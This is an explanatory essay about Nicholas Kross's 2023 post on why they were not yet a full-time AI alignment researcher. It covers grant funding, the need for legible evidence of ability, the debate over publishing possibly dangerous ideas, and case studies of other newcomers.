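# Nicholas Kross on the barriers to becoming a full-time alignment researcher

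## The 2023 post and its author

*Why I'm Not (Yet) A Full-Time Technical Alignment Researcher* is a short first-person essay that Nicholas Kross, a software engineer, posted on the EA Forum on 25 May 2023. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The essay also appeared on Kross's blog and on LessWrong, a related forum where a lot of writing about AI alignment first comes out. Kross wanted to research alignment for a living and suspected they could be good at it. The essay lists, in eleven numbered points, what stood in the way.

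Technical alignment research is scientific and mathematical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Some researchers run experiments, training a model and testing whether a method for controlling its behaviour works. Others work closer to pure mathematics or philosophy, on questions such as what it means for a machine to have a goal, and Kross is mostly interested in this kind of work. People in the field distinguish alignment from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. One of Kross's problems is that the two overlap.

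### How alignment researchers earned a living in 2023

Very few people did this work full time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay arguing that the effort was far too small, repeated an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and called it plausible.

The steadiest income came from a job as an alignment researcher, either at an AI company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or at one of a few nonprofits. These included Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the group. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide for newcomers, says that jobs for theorists were especially rare and that readers might do more good in AI governance, policy or security.

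People without such a job could ask for a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals, mainly for reducing risks from AI. John Wentworth, an independent researcher whose work matters a good deal to Kross, lived on such grants. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021), a public list of that round's grants, includes $35,000 for him to test one of his central hypotheses. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth put his income at about $90,000 a year and argued that the field suits independent researchers unusually well because nobody has the right concepts yet, so they lose little by not having a laboratory's agenda to follow. The fund commonly offered new people, who lacked Wentworth's track record, roughly 70% of what they would earn in industry. One reader questioned this rule in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023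 grant recommendations*.

Mentored fellowships took people at an earlier stage. MATS, then called SERI MATS, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 15 mentors took on 60 scholars in the summer of 2023. Of these scholars, 88% had at least a bachelor's degree. Only 13% had a PhD and another 10% were studying for one, so someone with just a bachelor's degree was not out of place.

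### Kross's background

Kross was such a person. They have a degree in computer science, with a minor in mathematics, from the Rochester Institute of Technology in upstate New York, where they helped run the effective altruism club. In May 2023 they had a full-time remote programming job.

Kross had been thinking about a move for some time. Around 2020, they commented under an OpenAI job advertisement on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, to ask for the quickest way to reach the level the company expected. By 2023 they had attended the meetings of an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, but neglected much of the reading. They had also done some research and writing for Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation, and written code for a toolkit that tests language models, though they thought somebody else later had to rewrite it. Kross also says in *NicholasKross's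 Shortform*, a running page of brief notes on LessWrong, that they entered three AI-related contests, won money in two and did poorly in the most technical one. Kross includes these shortcomings, which makes the record easier to believe but, as they were well aware, less impressive to an employer.

The research they hoped to do builds on Wentworth's. He studies how a mind reduces a complicated world to a manageable set of concepts, and whether different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. If they do, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and aim the system at them. In a companion post from the same month, *My AI alignment research agenda and threat model right now*, Kross hoped to use a theory of how minds form concepts to follow a "thought" through a neural network from input to output, and eventually to describe human values precisely enough for an AI system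 to fill in the rest by observation.

### The eleven points

Kross starts with the need to pay for rent and food. Most alignment researchers are not rich enough to fund their own work, so they apply for grants or jobs. Funders and employers want evidence beforehand that an applicant knows what they are doing. Kross calls evidence that satisfies them "legible". Papers, degrees, code and references are legible because a stranger can check them quickly.

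The usual advice to newcomers is to write up their ideas in public, read other people's and join the discussion until they have done enough. Kross sees a danger in this, because an idea for aligning AI systems, particularly one that works on today's systems, may also help somebody build more powerful ones. People in the field use the word "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the person who holds it but dangerous if it spreads. Kross planned to build on the work on abstraction, and so expected some of their own best ideas to be exfohazards.

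Kross also considers ways an applicant could show skill without publishing original ideas. A clever new machine-learning algorithm would carry the same danger. Public notes on extensive technical reading would show that a person is conscientious, but not that they can do research. Another technical project would take time that might be better spent on original work, and Kross believed that time was short. In the companion post, an AI takeover could start within a year and a half and would probably happen within ten years. Getting rich first, which Kross had already spent a lot of spare time trying to do, would take even longer.

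Kross also did not think their record would pass at MIRI and OpenAI, which they took to be selecting for "world-class" ability. They thought they were best at things nobody measures well, such as learning fast and coming up with ideas. Their measurable credentials looked only decent to them: a degree, a math score above 700 on the SAT (the American college entrance test), an internship that involved the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and some half-forgotten courses.

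The next three points concern energy. Kross's job is comfortable, but they are tired after it, partly because of an irregular sleep cycle, and thinking and writing carefully about alignment is also work. They have ADHD, and the medication that helps with it disturbs their sleep if they take it to do research in the evening. They suspect that bad sleep also explains why their working memory seems weak to them.

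Lastly, Kross would like to work with someone who knows more formal mathematics and could help with that and with the writing. They anticipate the complaint that this sounds like having the ideas while somebody else does the work, and concede that it is partly fair.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Kross wrote a list of obstacles rather than a proof, and several of them overlap. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

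1. Kross cannot afford to do full-time research without an income, so they need a grant or a job.
2. Funders and employers pay only people who can give them legible evidence of ability in advance.
3. The standard evidence is original ideas, published. Some of the ideas Kross is likely to have would be unsafe to publish.
4. Other ways of showing ability carry the same danger, or prove diligence rather than talent, or take too long.
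5. What Kross can already show leaves out their best skills and falls short of what the most selective employers look for.
6. Producing better evidence means working in the evenings, and after a full-time job Kross has too little energy for that.
7. A collaborator with stronger mathematics might make up for much of this, but Kross does not know whether anyone would fund or hire them on that basis.

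If all seven hold, Kross stays where they are until somebody offers money, help or time without asking for the proof first.

The middle of the chain is an argument by elimination, so it holds only if every affordable way of proving ability fails. One modest project that impressed a funder without helping anyone build a stronger AI system would refute it, however sound the other premises are. Kross doesn't claim to have ruled out every such project, and writes only that proof and secrecy conflict "at least some of the time".

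The premise about energy doesn't depend on any of this, since a person with a harmless project still has to do it on weekday evenings. Lack of energy is also the problem that money would relieve most directly, and Kross seems to have thought so. The companion post names six constraints: funding, mathematical talent, mathematical concepts, notation, working memory and mental stamina. Kross then calls funding the only real bottleneck, arguing that full-time work would include solving or easing the other five. That is easy to accept for notation and stamina but harder for talent, since a salary buys time to find out whether a person has talent and may do little to supply it.

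### Grounds for hope

Kross ends the list "cautiously optimistic" and hopes to start full-time research "within the next year or two", or by about May 2025. One reason is Tamsin Leake, who had gone from independent game development to a research grant and then to running Orthogonal, an alignment nonprofit, in what Kross considered a shockingly short time.

The dates support this. In the summer of 2022 Leake was one of five people chosen for the first round of Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers that paid a stipend and covered travel and housing. The LTFF funded it and Conjecture, an AI company in London, hosted it. By 5 May 2023 Leake, who posts as carado, was describing Orthogonal as recently announced (*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, carado, 2023). The nonprofit came about nine months after the incubator started.

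Leake's case is a less encouraging precedent for Kross than it looks. Leake had been publishing ideas about alignment under that name, and one LessWrong reader who welcomed the new organisation thought the earlier posts were enough to show that it deserved funding. So Leake did produce legible evidence, and did so in the standard way, by writing in public. The case does show that something other than an academic career or a job at a famous laboratory could satisfy a funder, and that things could then move quickly.

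Kross closes the post by asking for advice. They want to know whether they are too paranoid or too modest, whether they are missing one or two key things, or whether they would be a burden to any project they joined.

### Reception and later record

The post got 11 points on the EA Forum, a score based on readers' votes. Its only comment came from someone building a project, not yet launched, for people with the same worries. This was an ordinary result for Kross. One post from the month before, on the need to write more clearly, reached 71 points, while several others stayed at 4 or 5.

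The discussion on LessWrong was more useful. A guest manager of the LTFF wrote that the fund was often keen to pay people to try alignment research for about six months, and encouraged Kross to apply. The manager said AI safety also needed people in strategy, policy and testing what AI systems can do. Kross replied that they already had the fund on their list but hadn't been sure it still made such grants. Another reader said they would probably apply too.

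That answer shows that the second premise, "Funders want proof first," was Kross's expectation of how funders would treat them. Kross describes no rejected application in the post, and at the time they had not yet applied to the fund most likely to take them. The expectation may well have been correct, but they had not tested it.

Only part of what Kross did afterwards is on record. When the post came out, Kross was about to join the online part of Wentworth's group in that summer's MATS round. In a later Alignment Forum comment, Kross mentions having thought through alignment problems at SERI MATS, but not how long they stayed or what they produced. They also grew close to Orthogonal. In an undated note on the shortform page, Kross lists some posts they might write "partly because I'm working with Orxl", a short name for the group. On the donation page where Leake introduces Orthogonal,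 Kross appears as a donor, calls it the best alignment group then active and vouches for its members from personal experience. It is unclear from these sources whether Orthogonal ever paid Kross.

The two years ran out in May 2025. In October 2025, Kross's Alignment Forum profile still described them as doing theoretical alignment and related study "in my free time". A January 2026 copy of Kross's EA Forum profile lists them as working in software testing and looking for technical or governance work in AI safety. Neither profile is good evidence of what Kross was doing on those dates, because people often forget to update their profiles and the text may be out of date.

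Kross's own posts and comments give firmer dates, but they stop earlier. In the latest post on one list of their EA Forum posts, from January 2024, Kross asks whether principled mass outreach about AI risk is possible. Their comments continue at least into the winter of 2024–25, when they considered whether the incoming American administration would keep the AI boom going. None of this suggests that Kross had a full-time alignment job, though they could easily have taken one without mentioning it on a forum.

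## Proving ability to funders

Being able to do good research if funded is different from having legible evidence of that ability, meaning evidence a funder can check quickly. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth tells applicants that they need a good plan and the skills to carry it out, and that they then have to make both visible to grant reviewers.

A capable applicant may have little evidence of their ability to show funders. One alignment researcher recalled on LessWrong that a senior member of the field had doubted their mathematical ability because they had avoided math in high school and never entered a contest. In 2017 the senior person admitted the mistake, though the researcher's own verdict was still "we'll see". Evidence can also make an applicant look more capable than they are, since a good degree and tidy code don't show whether someone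 can find a question worth asking. Selectors still rely on these signals when they have many applicants and little time. Applications to MATS, for example, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

The LTFF seems to have been more flexible than Kross feared. Wentworth relays a rough model from one of the fund's managers, in which successful applicants usually have one of three things: an application that clearly shows they understand the alignment problem and have a real strategy, which is rare; a reference from somebody the managers trust; or public writing that shows the same understanding. The list doesn't include degrees or test scores. Wentworth expects most newcomers to rely on public writing.

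### What a funder could check about Kross

A funder could confirm Kross's degree, test score and software jobs in an afternoon. These would show that Kross can program and was good at school mathematics, but would show little about Kross's ability to do research.

Besides learning fast and having ideas, Kross lists technical intuition, very broad general knowledge, clear thinking and curiosity among their strengths that nobody measures. Kross also claims "a good bit of security mindset" (the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail) and a good understanding of the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They wish there were a quick online test for the mental skills that alignment research needs.

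Some of these skills plausibly matter. Wentworth thinks the field needs people with unusual combinations of knowledge, and says he got a lot of his own insight from systems biology, economics and chaos theory. Exams don't test for such combinations. But newcomers probably don't yet have some of the qualities funders would most like to measure. Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, seems to develop mostly as people watch many ideas succeed or fail.

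Unmeasured strengths are also the easiest to overrate in yourself. Kross could fail a mathematics exam, but there is no exam for curiosity or idea generation, so nothing corrects an inflated opinion of them. Kross says they learn fast when they have enough energy and sleep. That may well be true, but it also lets them blame any slow month on tiredness. Wentworth quotes a warning from Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that people who try to go where nobody has gone usually take the most obvious direction, where everyone else has already been.

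Kross won money in two contests, which gave some outside evidence about their ideas and writing. The 2023 post doesn't list these wins among Kross's credentials. The wins are modest, but a funder could check them, and they are more relevant to research than an SAT score.

### Why the usual proofs fall short

Kross's reasons for rejecting the other kinds of proof are not equally good.

The complaint that public notes show only diligence is true of summaries, but notes that disagree with the reading can show more. Wentworth calls it a very promising sign when a newcomer finds an existing strategy obviously wrong for reasons most LessWrong readers would miss.

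The time a technical project would take from original research depends on the project's size. Two months is about 11% of the eighteen months in Kross's shortest forecast for an AI takeover, and under 2% of the ten years in their longer one. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend for a chance at full-time work, though the same project would take longer if done in the evenings.

Kross has a better point about new machine-learning algorithms, and even people who favour open publication agree with it. One of them wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that anyone who finds a simple trick for training models more efficiently, and confirms by experiment that it works, should think again before publishing. The commenter doubted that people often do this by accident, because testing such a trick takes deliberate effort, and anyone who makes that effort should notice that they are doing capabilities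 work.

### The conflict between proof and secrecy

Kross's main worry is that an original idea good enough to impress funders may be too dangerous to publish. Kross assumes that funders can only give credit for work they can see. For a theorist without a record, the most convincing work is a good original idea. But a good idea about how minds or neural networks work may also help capabilities researchers, and Kross expected to have ideas of this kind. A better idea is stronger evidence of ability, but it may also be more dangerous to share. If publishing an idea would do more harm than good, Kross should keep it private, and then funders never see it.

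The argument's weak step is inferring that Kross must publish an idea because a funder must see it. The argument also assumes that good ideas are dangerous fairly often, since someone with ten good ideas, one of them dangerous, can publish the other nine.

Kross explained the danger in more detail three days after the post, in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (2023). Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. In Kross's view, a project is dangerous if it makes an AI system's thoughts easier to understand without providing a reliable way to change them, because developers can use that understanding to make the system more powerful. Work that helps people steer the system is less dangerous. Kross concluded that interpretability results had so far been "often ignored or not-very-useful in practice", which is a good reason to doubt that a first paper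 by an unknown researcher would do much damage. Kross published the essay openly as a contest entry, and it showed how Kross thinks about a technical subject without giving anybody a method for building AI.

The word "exfohazard" for such dangerous ideas seems to come from Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. A reader proposed "outfohazard" for information that endangers society, such as the DNA sequence of smallpox. Yudkowsky added that his mind kept changing it to "exfohazard", so he guessed that was the word. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an explainer on the EA Forum, also credits him with it. Thane Ruthenis was using it in a title by December 2022, according to *Information hazards*, LessWrong's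 index of posts on the subject.

Some readers disliked the distinction, and one worried that any short word for information that somebody wants suppressed would be useful to people with bad motives. The person who has an idea may also not be well placed to judge whether it is an exfohazard, because that depends on its effects.

### The dispute over publishing

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) is one of the most forceful arguments for withholding research. Leake argues that many more people are trying to build very powerful AI than to align it, that they have more money, and that published ideas reach both groups. Alignment is also the harder problem, so an idea that speeds up both groups equally may still lead to the dangerous system being built first. She adds that almost no research helps only alignment, since most alignment designs are a few changes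 away from an unaligned system. She therefore tells researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities and, if it doesn't, not to justify publishing it by saying its effect is small.

Conjecture, the London company that hosted Leake's incubator, took a milder view in its secrecy policy. It expected some staff to come across ways of making AI more powerful while working on alignment, and set rules for containing these. But its managers also thought that sharing information makes people better at alignment research, and that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food".

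Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, gave the most useful reply to Leake. He thinks it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and hard to get anyone to act on it without a reputation for being right. Capabilities researchers already have too many ideas and don't know which ones work. He also thinks that fear of saying something dangerous turns into fear of thinking about it, which does more harm. Another reader argued that if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and are about as good, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%. Halving the pace of safety work to avoid an even smaller speedup would be a bad trade.

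This reasoning is about averages, and Leake's side can answer that a few results matter far more than the rest. One commenter cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that came out of safety research and helped OpenAI turn a raw text predictor into a popular product. Others doubted it had made that much difference. One critic asked for a list of such cases and suggested that a trusted third party could check them if they were too dangerous to publish, but nobody in the exchange produced a list.

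In a comment on their forum page, Kross continued Leake's list of objections and answers. Kross copied word for word Leake's advice that people with nowhere private to share research should keep it to themselves or, if they find that hard, take up a video game instead. The other entries aren't in Leake's post and seem to be Kross's own. They tell readers not to share even failed ideas, because sharing them would save other people from pursuing them. Kross also wrote that anyone impatient for a private channel should build one, and that people with clever ideas about AI can find money and status in some other way. In a separate comment, Kross quoted Gao's view that alignment researchers gain a lot from understanding how leading capabilities researchers hope to reach their goal. Kross agreed, especially on strategy, but found Gao's reason too general.

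The rule about failed ideas is much stricter than anything in the 2023 post, where proving ability conflicted with secrecy only some of the time. A newcomer who followed it could hardly publish any research. One reader asked Leake, who had become established by publishing, how people were supposed to establish themselves as researchers if they couldn't contribute in public.

### How often a newcomer's idea is dangerous

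The closest case to Kross's is *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, in which another newcomer urged people to be careful about what they publish. It starts with a rough estimate for the whole field. It assumes that safety researchers are 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, that they speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly, and that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplying these numbers puts the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit. The newcomer wanted to make the same estimate for a single publication, but admitted that real numbers were "essentially impossible to conjure" and took this as a reason for caution.

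Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, disagreed. He wrote that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", and that many become so anxious that they give up. A reader who was seriously worried about alignment research speeding up capabilities agreed with him about beginners, and thought the danger came mainly from people who had been in the field for years and had begun to make progress. The newcomer objected that such a mistake can't be undone. Nanda answered that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, so what matters is how large the harm is likely to be. The newcomer later added a note to the post accepting his criticism and saying they had been too new to judge which research was dangerous.

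One change of mind doesn't show how often the danger is real, and nobody seems to have counted. Still, the agreement between Nanda and someone much more worried than him is fairly persuasive. Kross could answer that they aren't a typical beginner and their ideas might be unusually good. That may be true, but the answer assumes the ability that the funder is trying to check.

Secrecy also makes it harder for Kross to check this ability. One of the people who agreed with Gao pointed out that researchers outside the big laboratories can't easily tell how far the field has got, so they tend to overestimate how new their ideas are. If they are too scared to investigate an idea, they may go on thinking it is better than it is. Kross's belief that they are good at generating ideas and their fear of publishing could reinforce each other in this way for years.

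### Ways round the conflict

Kross could show an idea to one experienced person before deciding whether to publish it, as the newcomer who argued with Nanda did. But Nanda thought he would publish fewer posts if he had to run each one past a senior researcher, and a beginner would probably find it more intimidating than he does. There is also no good system for getting this kind of feedback. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes informal networks for passing documents around, which are hard to expand safely. Joining one requires somebody's trust, and a newcomer who has that already has the beginnings of a reference.

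In May 2023, though, Kross was in a better position than most newcomers, because they were about to join Wentworth's MATS group, and Wentworth knew the subject of their ideas better than almost anyone. Grant applications are also fairly private. The LTFF manager whom Wentworth quotes wished that applicants would write as if emailing him about their plans, and a person can explain a plan in an email without publishing it.

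The other way is to show skill on problems where the answer wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful system. Even Leake thought it was mostly fine to publish some work, such as decision theory and other research on what goals an AI system should have rather than how to make it pursue them. One reader thought some of her examples would help capabilities too. Kross's own agenda included describing human values precisely, which is close to what Leake had in mind, and one good piece of work on that question would have given a funder something to read.

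### Wentworth's complaint about visible output

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth later argued that the field rewards the wrong kind of proof of ability. The essay opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same by working on problems that are easy to make progress on.

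Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at middling universities. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people would find it hard to check. She learns why the problem is difficult, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can find the truth. He produces some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks Bob's results do nothing for the main problem, but funders can see them. After this happens many times, most of the people left in the field are like Bob.

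Researchers also avoid hard problems before any funder gets involved. Wentworth thinks that when they reach the difficult part and see nowhere to start, they switch to something easier and justify it afterwards.

This gives some support to Kross's complaint that funders see the wrong things, but it doesn't help Kross much. Wentworth blames the weakness of the field partly on recruiting ordinary science and engineering students through effective altruism clubs. He thinks the hard problems need roughly the technical skill of a physicist with a doctorate, and that there is no substitute for years of study. Kross had a bachelor's degree and had helped run such a club. Wentworth also has a bachelor's degree and says the skill matters rather than the certificate, but his undergraduate courses covered far more than most people's.

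Readers have disagreed sharply about the essay. One hostile reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars and was mostly complaining that other people's taste in research differs from his. The reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensibly choosing problems that people can solve. Gao pointed out that in many fields most work is bad, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. A more favourable reviewer found the account of recruitment and of avoiding hard problems insightful, but thought people with well-developed taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

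Wentworth assumes that easy problems are the wrong ones and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. As he says, the selection effect doesn't depend on this assumption. Funders who reward tangible results will keep more Bobs than Alices whether or not Bob's work is useful. They could correct for this slightly by asking Alice to write up why she got stuck. In an hour, a funder could read a clear account of why a problem is hard and learn more about her than from a small result on an easier question.

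## Paying for the time to learn

Producing anything that might convince a funder takes free time, and Kross had little of it. In a short post at the top of their LessWrong page, Kross writes, "I need slack to signal much of anything useful about myself," where slack means spare time, energy and money. They add that they would have to send those signals before anyone gave them the slack.

Kross had described the circle in this post before the May essay. The post is undated, but it mentions a 2022 conference in San Francisco, and Kross had already pinned it when they wrote another note soon after 5 March 2023. They thought the circle also kept them out of a better programming job, because the usual ways to impress those employers (coding projects at home, night classes, certificates) take up evenings too.

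### Evenings after a full-time job

Kross's job required a daily morning call and several hours online at the same time as their colleagues, which fitted badly with a sleep cycle that tends to drift later. Evening medication disturbed their sleep, so a night of study could also make the next day harder. Kross also noticed that the more browser tabs they needed open to discuss or cite something, the less likely they were to write about it. Tiredness therefore made it harder to write even a careful public post, the easiest kind of proof to produce.

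A pay rise would not have removed the morning call. In another note, Kross describes an ideal day that starts at noon or later and includes four to twelve hours of intense alignment work. Their job ruled out that schedule, but a grant would allow it. Kross's view that funding was "the only real bottleneck" is easier to accept if the money also buys control over their timetable. Even that control might not have been enough, since Kross could still have slept badly without the job.

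Another LessWrong user had a similar difficulty even with help. They had trained for a kind of work that drained them, decided to try alignment research, and talked regularly with an alignment researcher about what to learn and write. They planned to write one short article extending a paper they had enjoyed. They never finished it, and said this was mainly because they had put little time into it. This person had advice and a manageable project, two of the things Kross wanted, but those weren't enough without the time to use them.

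### Doubt about being "cut out" for it

In the pinned post, Kross says they don't know whether they are "cut out" for alignment work, even after a round of coaching from AI Safety Support, a group that advises newcomers, and talking to many people at the conference. Kross thought people in the field had an incentive never to discourage anyone, but gave little real support to those who hadn't shown their ability. If that is right, newcomers can learn almost nothing about their own ability from being encouraged.

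Paying for your own trial is riskier when you don't know whether you'll be good at research. Someone who spends years of savings on six months of research and then finds they are bad at it has lost the savings and perhaps a good job. A trial grant moves most of that risk to the funder, who can spread it over many people.

Kross also suspected that some of their excuses were "fake in some way", but couldn't tell which. That is hard to work out while dealing with a job, poor sleep and little money all at once. Six paid months would let Kross leave the job and see which of the other problems remained.

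Other people have held back for similar reasons. The LessWrong user junk heap homotopy wrote in their shortform that the biggest thing that put them off becoming an AI safety researcher was believing they weren't smart enough, which they now regard as "everyone's favourite cope". A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* replied to someone who had tried the career and not made it. The commenter regretted that people often treat training for AI safety as an all-or-nothing bet, and suggested helping to train others or giving feedback on their proposals instead.

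### The offer of six months' pay

The LTFF's guest manager recommended six-month trial grants to Kross. These grants partly addressed the circle. They paid the fund's usual 70% of industry wages, and the fund could keep supporting people whose trial went well. Kross hadn't known whether such grants still existed, so part of the barrier was missing information.

Kross's uncertainty was reasonable. When Kross posted the essay, the fund's last report on its grants dated from December 2021. The next report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covered January 2022 to April 2023 and didn't appear until at least July. It lists dozens of grants for study or early research.

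The fund's written rules also allowed for applicants without a research record. Bergal and colleagues say applicants had to show they had the skills for the work or study they planned, through experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". Those who wanted money to learn had to show a strong interest in the field and some familiarity with it. That is much easier than producing original research, and Kross could probably have met the requirement in May 2023.

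To set the pay, managers estimated what an applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where the applicant planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, they paid the requested amount. If not, they considered changing it, but they were more willing to lower a high request than to raise a low one, so someone who asked for little could get less than 70%. The guest manager told another reader that 70% was still the norm for later grants, but that the fund might pay the full wage of someone who would otherwise earn $50,000 and less than 70% to someone who would earn $300,000.

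Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's permanent managers, explained in the 2023 report that the fund wanted to pay enough that talented people wouldn't all stay in industry, but not so much that it attracted people looking for easy money with little supervision.

### What the time costs

Suppose a programmer earns $80,000 a year and saves $12,000 of it. (These figures are invented.) Six months' salary is $40,000, and 70% of that gives a trial grant of $28,000. Saving that much would take the programmer two years and four months. Kross's shortest forecast for the start of an AI takeover was eighteen months, so on that forecast the takeover would start ten months before the programmer had saved enough.

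The grant is worth less than it looks, because the programmer has to pay tax on it and loses the benefits of a job. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By his estimate, $28,000 is worth about $20,000 to $23,300 in ordinary wages, or 50% to 58% of what the programmer used to earn.

Saving looks better for someone who can live cheaply. If six months of living cost $12,000, the programmer would have enough after one year. Kross had been looking into buying cheap land in another state and living in a shed. They wanted to be able to afford the site after less than a year of saving, live in a shed there legally, get decent internet, and reach a grocery store within half an hour. They weren't sure such a place existed, or how much work it would take to set up.

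A commenter on LessWrong suggested that would-be researchers work a normal job three or four days a week and do AI safety on the other one or two. For the programmer, dropping one day a week would cost $16,000 a year before tax, more than they save now. They would need two and a half years of these free days to match six months of full-time study, about as long as it would take to save up. But they could start studying at once and keep their job, so this is a decent option for anyone whose employer agrees.

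### Kross's $30,000 idea

Kross had already thought of asking for about this much money. In the March 2023 note, they proposed a website that would collect everything known about technical alignment. Building it would teach Kross the field, show what they could do and help other people. They wanted about $30,000, all upfront, without having to do an unpaid demonstration first, and wondered "who in their right mind would fund it".

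The amount was ordinary. In November 2022 the LTFF had given Matthias Georg Mayer $24,000 for six months to study and to look for ways of describing computational systems in meaningful concepts, a topic close to Kross's interests. In February 2023 it had given $30,000 for six months of independent research to Tamsin Leake, whose career gave Kross hope in the May essay. But Leake had already published a good deal, so Kross couldn't assume that the fund would treat the two of them the same way.

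The fund had paid for similar projects. In June 2022 it gave Gergely Szucs $70,000 to spend six months writing an overview of alignment research and beginning to contribute to it. In March 2023, around the time of Kross's note, it gave Robert Miles $54,962 to pay more writers for AISafety.info, a site meant to be a single place to learn about AI safety. Kross complained elsewhere on the page that they had found that project, under its older name of Stampy, only by accident. A funder might reasonably have asked why Kross should build a second site, but joining the first would have served two of Kross's three purposes, learning the field and showing their ability.

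Asking for all the money in advance was the harder part. The LTFF paid people before they had produced research, but it wanted some sign that they could do what they proposed. A few sample pages might have been enough, and would have taken several evenings rather than several months.

### Jay Bailey

Jay Bailey's background was similar to Kross's. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science, which included little mathematics, from a university he ranked around 1,000th in the world. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon. His only experience with machine learning was half of an online course.

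The LTFF awarded Bailey $79,120 in June 2022. He had spent days worrying about how much to request, then gave the fund three amounts, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutoring and computing. The official guidance was to spend one or two hours on the application if you already had a study plan. Bailey took a bit longer and later decided he had polished it too much.

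He studied mathematics, machine learning and alignment, aiming for 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managing about 20. After five months he won a place at SERI MATS, the mentored fellowship, for two months of full-time research in Berkeley. The fellowship took up part of the grant period and he still owed the fund six to eight weeks of study, so he had probably done 360 to 400 hours by then. Someone studying for five good hours a week after work would need about a year and a half to do as much.

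The salary gave Bailey those hours, but he also credits other help. AI Safety Support, which had coached Kross, helped Bailey write his study plan, and people at laboratories where he hoped to work told him which prerequisites he could skip. He had expected to need a whole course in linear algebra before touching PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, but that turned out to be quite wrong. Tutors also helped him learn faster.

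Bailey's case is good evidence that the circle could be broken. The fund paid a software engineer with no research record, and the study he did with the money helped him get into a selective fellowship. When he wrote about it around the end of 2022, he didn't yet have a permanent job, and his second plan was to apply for another grant. He also wanted to be a research engineer, which has a fairly clear list of skills to learn. It is harder to write a study plan for the conceptual work that Kross preferred, and harder to tell after six months whether the study has gone well.

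### Prometheus

A LessWrong user called Prometheus had a worse time. They had wanted to work on AI since 2015 and took a computer science degree for that reason, but put off moving into the field until they felt established and had earned enough money. In the autumn of 2022 they left a job in cybersecurity, accepted an LTFF grant and prepared for a year of study. They felt content for the first time in a while. Two months later ChatGPT came out, and many other people became interested in AI.

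About a year later Prometheus was still looking for a place in the field. They had done some temporary work for an organisation short of money and had sometimes reached the final interview at large laboratories. In rejection emails, AI safety organisations usually cited 400 to 700 applications for a single job. Prometheus couldn't tell whether persisting was sensible or was bringing them closer to permanent unemployment, and feared that AI would also eliminate their old kind of job.

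The funding gave Prometheus the time to study that they had lacked in 2022, but earning a living afterwards remained a problem. They blame the competition, which is plausible, though their account doesn't describe any research from the funded year, so it is hard to say how strong a candidate they had become. Several readers thought Prometheus should look for security work protecting AI systems from theft, where their old career would be an advantage.

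Kross would have faced the same risk. A trial grant gives a person time to produce proof, but after six months they need a second funder or an employer to accept that proof. Someone who leaves a comfortable remote job for the trial may not be able to go back.

One LessWrong commenter, replying to a post about becoming an independent researcher, warned that newcomers who were too enthusiastic about that life could take financial risks they couldn't afford. The commenter, who had once longed for it too, advised building up savings first and deciding in advance to look for another job if their income hadn't reached a certain level after a fixed period. Another person had kept their industry job and done research as a hobby until they had a new source of income, so they never had a gap in employment. They admitted that some jobs leave no energy for this, which was Kross's complaint.

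### How hard the grants were to get

The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or half of those it didn't reject at first glance. Its median response time was 29 days. These figures cover all applicants, including established researchers and organisations, so a beginner's chances were probably lower.

They were also getting worse. Bergal and colleagues report that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Bailey's award came before that change. By 3 July 2023, less than six weeks after Kross's essay, the fund had under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it still wanted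 to make.

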